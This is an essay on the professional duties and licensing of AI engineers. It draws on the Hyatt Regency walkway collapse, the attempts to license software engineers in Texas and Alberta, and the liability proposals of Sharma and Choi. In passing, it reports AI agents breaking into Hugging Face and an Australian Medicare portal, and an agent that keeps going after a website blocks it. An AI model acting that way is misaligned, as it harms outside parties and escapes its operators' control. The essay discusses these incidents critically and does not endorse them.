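An engineer who discovers a breach can immediately report it in writing within the company and say who outside needs to know. This takes little effort and does not require a finished investigation. The 29 days after August 12 mainly concern what OpenAI did with information it already had. If the security staff had pressed managers to warn Australia and the managers had wanted to wait, the staff would have done most of what they could.

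The company has to do the rest because it has the contacts and the credibility. It could have telephoned the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, in August. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, in September and, by Marles's account, did not mention the breach. An engineer who contacted the Australians without permission might have warned them sooner but could have lost their job, and whistleblower law protects only some people who do this.

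An early report may be wrong, and publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it can help attackers. These are reasons to wait a little, but they don't justify keeping the weakness from the people who can repair it. A company could send them a short private warning within a day or two, mark it as preliminary, and correct it later.

Australia has not yet decided how quickly companies must report AI incidents. The review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty and sets no start date. A legal deadline would help engineers as well as the government, because it is easier to tell a manager that the law requires a report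 by Friday than to argue that sending one would be responsible. But the deadline should probably run from when the company could reasonably have discovered the incident. If it ran from actual discovery, a company could avoid reporting incidents by not checking its records.

### Withdrawal

Withdrawing a system is the duty an employee has the least power to carry out. An engineer can halt a test they are running, and should do so if the agent is attacking someone's website. But an engineer who secretly switched off a product that 100 million people relied on might do more harm than the fault did, for instance if a hospital was using it. The decision needs someone who can compare the two harms and has the authority to act. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would slow down its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, a step no engineer could have ordered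 alone.

Engineers can, however, make withdrawal possible. They can keep the previous version ready so the company can return to it within minutes, or build the system so that someone can cut off its internet access and leave the rest running. Before release, when nobody has a launch to defend, they can also ask what evidence would make the company withdraw the model. If the company had agreed to act after one confirmed break-in, it would find the first one harder to explain away.

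A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download a copy and keep running it after the developer has found a fault. The developer can warn people and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make them use it. Engineers therefore have a stronger reason to test such a model thoroughly and to object to publishing it if they have serious doubts. Their objections may not prevent the release, because AI companies do not generally need an engineer's signature to release a model.

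## Licensing engineers: the Hyatt Regency collapse, software exams and proposals for AI

American states license engineers, and a licensed engineer generally has to approve the design of a large structure, such as a bridge or hotel, and stamp the drawings with a personal seal before anyone can build it. That engineer is in responsible charge, which means they personally control the work issued under their seal and answer for it. An engineer who breaks a licensing law can lose the right to practice, whereas someone who breaks ACM's code of ethics can lose their membership.

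On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. Missouri later revoked the licenses of two engineers, Daniel Duncan and Jack Gillum, over a steel connection that neither had checked.

### One rod or two

One walkway crossed the lobby at the fourth floor, and another hung directly below it at the second. In the original design, six long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway to the beams of the lower one. Nuts and washers held up the beams at each level. Havens Steel, which made the steelwork, ran into fabrication problems and suggested two sets of shorter rods. One set would hang the upper walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the lower walkway from the upper one.

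Imagine two people hanging from a rope, one above the other. If both grip the rope, each pair of hands supports one person. If the lower person lets go and grabs the upper person's ankles, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands now support two people. The connections between the rods and the upper walkway were like those hands. If each walkway puts a load W on each of its connections, then:

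load on an upper connection, original design = W

load on an upper connection, as built = W + W = 2W

The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) found that the connection as originally designed would have had about 60% of the strength that the city's building code required. The change doubled the load on the connection without strengthening it, so the figure fell to 31%. The investigators estimated that 63 people were on the two walkways that evening, and concluded that the original design would have held them. The walkways as built could support little more than their own weight.

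### Why nobody checked

Duncan was the project engineer, and Gillum was his supervisor and the president of their firm, G.C.E. Duncan testified he had expected Havens to design the connection. Structural engineers often leave such work to the steel fabricator, but they have to say so on their drawings. Duncan's drawings made the connection's design look finished and left out the loads Havens would have needed to design it. Havens assumed the engineers had already designed it.

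Duncan had several chances to notice the mistake. A technician at his firm asked about the change from one rod to two, and he replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and he said it was, without having done the necessary calculations. Poor workmanship then caused the lobby's roof to collapse during construction, and the owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The engineers checked only the roof steel, but reported that they had also checked the walkways "and found them to be satisfactory".

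### A duty that engineers cannot delegate

A state commission heard 27 days of evidence and found both men guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision to revoke their licenses and the firm's certificate.

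Gillum had sealed the structural drawings, and Havens had then prepared its own, more detailed drawings for making the steel. Gillum argued that he had no authority over Havens' employees and so could not accept responsibility for what they drew. His argument is close to the compliance view, since it makes each person responsible only for their own part. But under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any of the plans was responsible for the whole engineering project unless a sealed statement excluded particular documents, and Gillum had not written one. The court called the duty "non-delegable", meaning that an engineer who gave the work to somebody else was still responsible for it.

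The engineers also argued that they had followed the custom of their profession by relying on the steelmaker. Courts usually take custom seriously in negligence cases, though they sometimes reject it, as Judge Hand did with the tugs that had no radios. The Missouri Court of Appeals called custom "simply irrelevant" here because the law already made the engineer responsible, and structural engineers in Missouri could not remove that duty by commonly neglecting it.

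The case didn't depend on the deaths either. The court said that the engineers became subject to discipline, at the latest, when the defective design was built into the hotel with their approval, "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred". A third walkway, which hung separately, had the same weak connections and never fell, though it would probably have failed during the building's life. A patient can't sue the developer of a triage model until the model has harmed her, but a licensing board with Missouri's powers could act as soon as an engineer carelessly approved the model.

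The rule is harsh on supervisors. Gillum answered for Duncan's failings as well as his own, and in principle a careful supervisor could lose a license over a subordinate's mistake. The court's justification was that discipline exists to protect the public rather than to punish, and that engineers accept this responsibility in exchange for the right to practice. Gillum himself was not a careful supervisor. (The court did reverse one finding against him, about the false report on the atrium, because the board had not included it in its charges.)

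In the Canadian highway case, Justice McLachlin wrote that a seal does not guarantee that a drawing is accurate. Her statement is compatible with Missouri's apparently opposite rule because the Canadian case concerned who should pay for a contractor's losses, while Missouri was deciding who could go on practicing. A legal system could reasonably protect engineers from personal liability for such losses and still revoke their licenses.

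Missouri did not require a license from engineers who worked for a manufacturer, such as Havens, on its own products. The court thought this was a good reason to hold Duncan and Gillum responsible, because otherwise unlicensed people could make engineering decisions for which no licensed engineer was responsible. Most states have a similar exemption, and it has left very few software engineers licensed.

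### Texas tries to license software engineers

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognized software engineering as a field in which people could be licensed. The Board hoped this would improve software and the teaching of it, and asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help decide what an exam should cover.

In May 1999 ACM's council refused to support licensing software engineers, saying it was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality. A year later it left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee had become too closely associated with licensing. The council explained in Communications of the ACM that people would take a license as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and that the field was too immature to give that assurance.

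ACM also set up a task force that included Helen Nissenbaum and was led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who blames most software accidents on flawed requirements. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Knight and Leveson raised several practical objections to licensing. Candidates for any engineering license had to take a general exam that included thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. Examiners used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had gone to court over subjective grading. Updating an exam typically took three years, and most states issued licenses for life.

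Their most damaging point was that the requirement would not have applied to almost everyone who designed or wrote safety-critical software, because nearly all states have an industry exemption that lets engineers work for a company without a license. The programmer of the X-ray stand and Boeing's MCAS engineers probably would not have needed one.

Two Rice University professors had been skeptical of the Texas scheme from the start. After four years, they reported with some relief in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it had had "practically no effect". No student had asked them about getting a license, but Rice had renamed its software engineering course "software construction".

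A national exam followed in 2013. The Texas board developed it with NSPE and two IEEE bodies, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). In its first five sittings, 81 people took it, and 19 registered for the next one. NCEES, the council that runs the exams, discontinued it after April 2019. IEEE-USA thought the general engineering exam was one obstacle, because many competent software engineers had not studied for it.

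These figures show that very few software engineers wanted a license they did not need, but they are poor evidence of how many would get one if they needed it. In 2001 about 40% of American civil engineers had a license but only 10% of electrical engineers did, presumably because states require sealed drawings for roads and buildings but not for most electrical products. If Texas had required a licensed engineer to approve the software in X-ray machines, the manufacturers would have found engineers to take the exam.

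### Canada's argument over a job title

Canadian provinces restrict who can use the title "engineer" as well as who can practice engineering. By 2002 Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialized in software. But many programmers call themselves software engineers without a license. Alberta's regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), went to court to stop two companies from using the title.

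The regulator lost its case in November 2023. The judge, John Little, found that nobody owned the title "software engineer" when people used it without implying they were licensed. Global News' *Engineers Canada urges Alberta to reconsider change to rules around engineer title* reported that the provincial government took the ruling as support for its view that the title did not affect public safety. Alberta then exempted the title by law, and a higher court ruled that this made the regulator's appeal moot. APEGA (2024) emphasizes that the exemption applies only to the title "software engineer".

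The exemption also applies only to the job title. According to APEGA's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act*, people who practice engineering at technology companies still need a license, and companies that provide engineering services need a permit. As written, Alberta's law therefore covers many employees whom most American states would exempt. But it is hard to say which programming counts as engineering, and the long dispute over the title did not settle who should approve software that could hurt someone.

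### Sharma's proposal for AI

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks AI engineers should need a license, as doctors do. She outlined the idea in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and developed it in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). The second paper opens with the Covid pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become, some within four weeks. One review examined 62 of these models and found none fit for clinical use, though some hospitals were already using such tools. Researchers blamed basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the models.

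Sharma's scheme would require courses on safety and ethics in AI degrees, very few of which require them now. Congress would set up a federal board to define AI engineering, decide who could enter the profession and help write detailed technical rules. Her model for these rules is the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which thousands of experts took six years to produce. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer, and the board could order more training, impose a fine, limit the engineer to certain kinds of work or revoke the engineer's license. Injured people could also sue individual engineers for malpractice.

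Sharma thinks engineers would benefit too. A hospital cannot order its doctors to commit malpractice, and an AI company would find it harder to order engineers to skip a required test if they could lose their licenses for skipping it. In October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, she repeated the proposal in an interview for Gosier's *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (2026). She said it would let engineers dissent without resigning, but was "not a quick fix". Her argument is much like Davis's for a shared code, but it adds a penalty, so that if nine programmers refuse to write dangerous software, a tenth who agrees to write it could lose the right to work.

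Sharma uses the Hyatt Regency collapse to argue that whoever gives final approval to an AI product should be responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the safety tests. In her account, the engineer approved a change to a part of the walkway that somebody else was managing, but the court found that the connection had been Duncan's job all along. Gillum supports her argument better, since he lost his license partly over drawings that another company had made.

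### Choi on malpractice, ordinary care and strict liability

Malpractice sounds like a strict standard, but it can protect professionals, because the jury generally asks only whether the defendant departed from customary practice.

Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, has proposed three tests for whether an occupation deserves this protection. The work must depend on subjective judgment, those judgments must carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and society must badly need the service. He earlier argued that software development passes all three, but in *AI Malpractice* (Choi 2024) he is much less sure that AI development does.

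He accepts that some AI systems will unavoidably cause harm. But he thinks developers exercise judgment mainly at the start, when they choose the data, the learning method and its settings, and even then they often reuse other people's choices. He expects experts to agree on more of these choices over time. In 2024 he thought society could still manage without AI, so it would not lose much if the threat of liability drove some developers away. He therefore recommends strict liability for now. Later, courts could apply the malpractice standard where experts disagree and ordinary care where they agree on a baseline.

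Suppose the engineers of the hospital's triage model never checked how it handled patients with unusual symptoms, and most of their competitors don't make such checks either. The choice of standard could then decide the case:

| Standard | What the court asks | Likely result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Did the model cause the harm, however careful its developers were? | Liable |
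| Ordinary care | Would a reasonably careful developer have made the check? | Possibly liable, because the check would have taken about an hour |
| Malpractice | Did the developers depart from customary practice? | Probably not liable |

Choi's claim that society can manage without AI is weaker now that so many people use it, though many of them could presumably stop without much trouble. Whether society can manage without AI probably varies from one system to another. A hospital can switch off its triage model and go back to its triage nurses only if it still employs them.

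Sharma replies that the lack of agreed standards is a reason to create a profession, because a licensing board would make engineers agree on some. She also points out that courts refuse to apply the malpractice standard to occupations without a license. Their refusal may be fortunate for now, because it would be safer to write good standards before protecting engineers who follow custom.

Sharma's and Choi's positions are more compatible than they seem, because a license applies to a person and strict liability would mostly fall on a company. A patient could collect damages from the developer without proving that anyone was careless, and a board could separately decide whether an engineer should keep approving medical models. This would also avoid one of the ACM task force's worries, that malpractice suits would let juries and insurers decide what good engineering is. The task force added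 that malpractice insurance cost up to $50,000 a year in some professions. Sharma expects employers to pay for it.

### Whether medicine is the right comparison

In 2019, Brent Mittelstadt doubted that principles alone could make AI ethical and explained how AI development differs from medicine. Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of making the patient better, and the law expects doctors to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect, and they may never meet those people. Medicine also has a long history of shared norms and tested ways of turning its principles into decisions about particular patients. AI development lacks both, as well as penalties comparable to those for medical malpractice.

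A license could supply the penalties and might gradually produce shared norms, but it could not give a company and the public the same interests. Structural engineers are licensed despite the same problem. The Hyatt's engineers, who were licensed in Missouri, worked for the hotel's owner and architect, not for the people in the lobby. Structural engineering may therefore be a better model for AI than medicine, because engineers in both structural engineering and AI work for a paying client rather than for the people at risk.

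Mittelstadt still suggested licensing, starting with the developers of high-risk systems, which avoids treating everyone who works on AI as a member of one profession. He also wanted people to focus more on the ethics of companies and less on the ethics of individual developers.

### Whether there is anything to examine

ACM's objection that software engineering had no agreed body of knowledge applies to much of AI. Nobody has a dependable way to keep a chatbot's safeguards working through a long conversation, or to make sure an agent stops when a website blocks it. An exam that took three years to update would also be hard to keep current. One finished in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, would still be in use now.

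But some of what AI engineers need to know changes slowly. They should keep test data separate from training data, check results for different groups of patients, and know how to work out how little 10,000 failure-free tests prove. The developers of the Covid tools apparently made mistakes of this kind. An exam could cover this knowledge. Sharma argues that no profession's standards are complete and that even a low minimum is worth having.

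An exam would probably do less good than the responsibility that comes with a license. Duncan and Gillum were both licensed, and nobody suggested they were unable to calculate the load on the connection. Most of the engineers who worked on MCAS or ChatGPT could presumably have passed any reasonable exam.

### Newcomers, other countries and open source

Licensed professionals have an interest in keeping competitors out. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and Sharma quotes a finding that cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. To prevent licensed AI engineers from shutting out competitors, she would give outsiders as many seats on the board as practicing engineers, and might let a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards.

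Licensing only the people who approve AI systems would be simpler. In construction, only the engineer who authorizes the design needs a license. A company with 500 developers might then need ten license holders, and a self-taught programmer could still get a job there. The board would also not have to decide whether testers, data labelers and project managers are engineers, a question that the ACM task force thought had no good answer.

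Companies may also threaten to leave. During the dispute in Alberta, the chief executive of the software company Jobber said it might consider leaving the province, according to The Logic's *Alberta to exempt software engineers from regulatory oversight ending long standing conflict*. In the interview with Gosier, Sharma acknowledged that slowing down American AI companies presents a similar difficulty because China is producing comparably powerful models.

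A government can avoid some of this by regulating the systems sold in its country rather than those developed there. A hotel in Kansas City has to satisfy Missouri's rules even if its designers work in Texas. Similarly, a country could require a licensed engineer to approve any triage model that its hospitals buy, and the developer couldn't avoid the requirement by moving its staff abroad. But the developer might refuse to sell to a small country with unusual rules, and a licensing law would do little about a foreign model that people can download for free.

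Sharma would exempt research labs and open-source projects, because a scientist who studies a new treatment is not yet practicing medicine. That seems right for a student who publishes a small model, but not for the unreleased agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The exemption should probably end once a system can affect people outside the lab.

For open-source models, the law could put the duty on whoever uses one for something dangerous. Missouri did roughly this when it exempted the steelmaker and held the engineers who approved the walkways responsible. If a hospital builds its triage system on a free model, a licensed engineer would have to approve the finished system, but the volunteers who wrote the model would not need a license. This works only if somebody installs the system for others, so it would not protect a teenager who downloads a model onto his own laptop.

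### Approving code that AI wrote

In Missouri it was a crime for engineers to seal plans they had neither prepared nor supervised in person. It is unclear how such a rule would apply to software that an AI agent wrote overnight.

Suppose a company's agents write 20,000 lines of code a day, and a careful reviewer can read 1,200 lines a day, at 200 lines an hour for six hours. The company would need about 17 reviewers. If it has two, they can read only 12% of the code and will approve the rest unread, much as Gillum approved drawings that nobody at his firm had properly reviewed.

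The ruling against Gillum makes it fairly clear that engineers could not pass their duty on to a program, since they cannot pass it on even to a steel company that employs its own engineers. NSPE's ethics board reached a similar conclusion about the engineer who barely looked at AI-drafted plans for groundwater infrastructure.

An engineer can still take responsibility for code without reading every line. A structural engineer does not watch every weld, and Duncan could have found the problem with a calculation. Someone approving software could demand tests written by people who had not seen the code, or limit what the program can do, as a hold-down button would have limited the X-ray device. If the evidence still wasn't good enough, the engineer would have to refuse to sign. So as AI writes more code, the case for licensing shifts from programmers to the people who approve the software.

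### Who would seal a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is the hardest kind of system to certify with an engineer's seal. The person who led the training may know little about how the company monitors users, and the head of safety may not know where all the data came from. A chief scientist who signed for everything would be in much the same position as Michael Teal, the 737 MAX's chief engineer.

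Several people could sign for different parts, such as the data, the tests and the monitoring. Missouri's law allowed something like this by letting engineers exclude particular documents from their seal. But the Hyatt walkways fell because of a connection that two companies each thought the other had designed, so somebody would also have to sign for how the parts work together. At OpenAI, that person would have had to ask whether the rule against quitting a conversation was safe with the safeguards the model actually had.

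An engineer asked to sign off on an AI system must be able to refuse. A refusal achieves little if the company can find another engineer who will sign, so the law could require the company to show the second engineer the first one's written reasons and send a copy to the regulator. Any engineer asked to sign would also need enough time and staff to investigate the system.

It is also unclear what the signature would certify. The Hyatt's engineers could have compared the load on the connection with its strength and seen that the connection didn't meet the building code. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a frontier model. An engineer who certified that one was safe would be guessing, and ACM's old objection that a license gives too much assurance would be correct.

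An engineer could honestly certify something narrower. The engineer might list the tests the company ran on a particular version of the model, their results, and every serious danger that anyone at the company knew about. The engineer might also certify that the remaining risk was within the regulator's limit, and name the people who would watch the model and could switch it off. A board could check most of this. The same kind of check could have caught the Hyatt's engineers, who reported inspecting the walkways when they had not.

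Such a statement could turn into a checklist, and engineers who completed it might stop looking for anything else. The signer should therefore also have to declare a well-founded belief that the model is safe enough to release, as the software engineering code of 1999 requires. This requirement is much vaguer, and engineers would reasonably worry about how a board might interpret it. But Missouri's commission applied a similarly vague standard, "conscious indifference", with the help of 27 days of evidence.

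A seal would also need limits on how long it lasts and what it covers. Havens made its drawings with the two sets of rods after Gillum had sealed the original design. AI companies often change a model after release, for example by rewriting its system prompt or giving it new tools, and a signature on the old version is weak evidence about the new one. Because the triage model would fail its test at the second hospital, an engineer there would have to decide separately whether to approve it. That second signature might be worth more than the developer's, because the engineer could test the model on the hospital's own patients. Nobody could do the same for every use of ChatGPT. For a model like that, an engineer could sign for the honesty of the test results and the precautions against the worst dangers, but probably not for much more.
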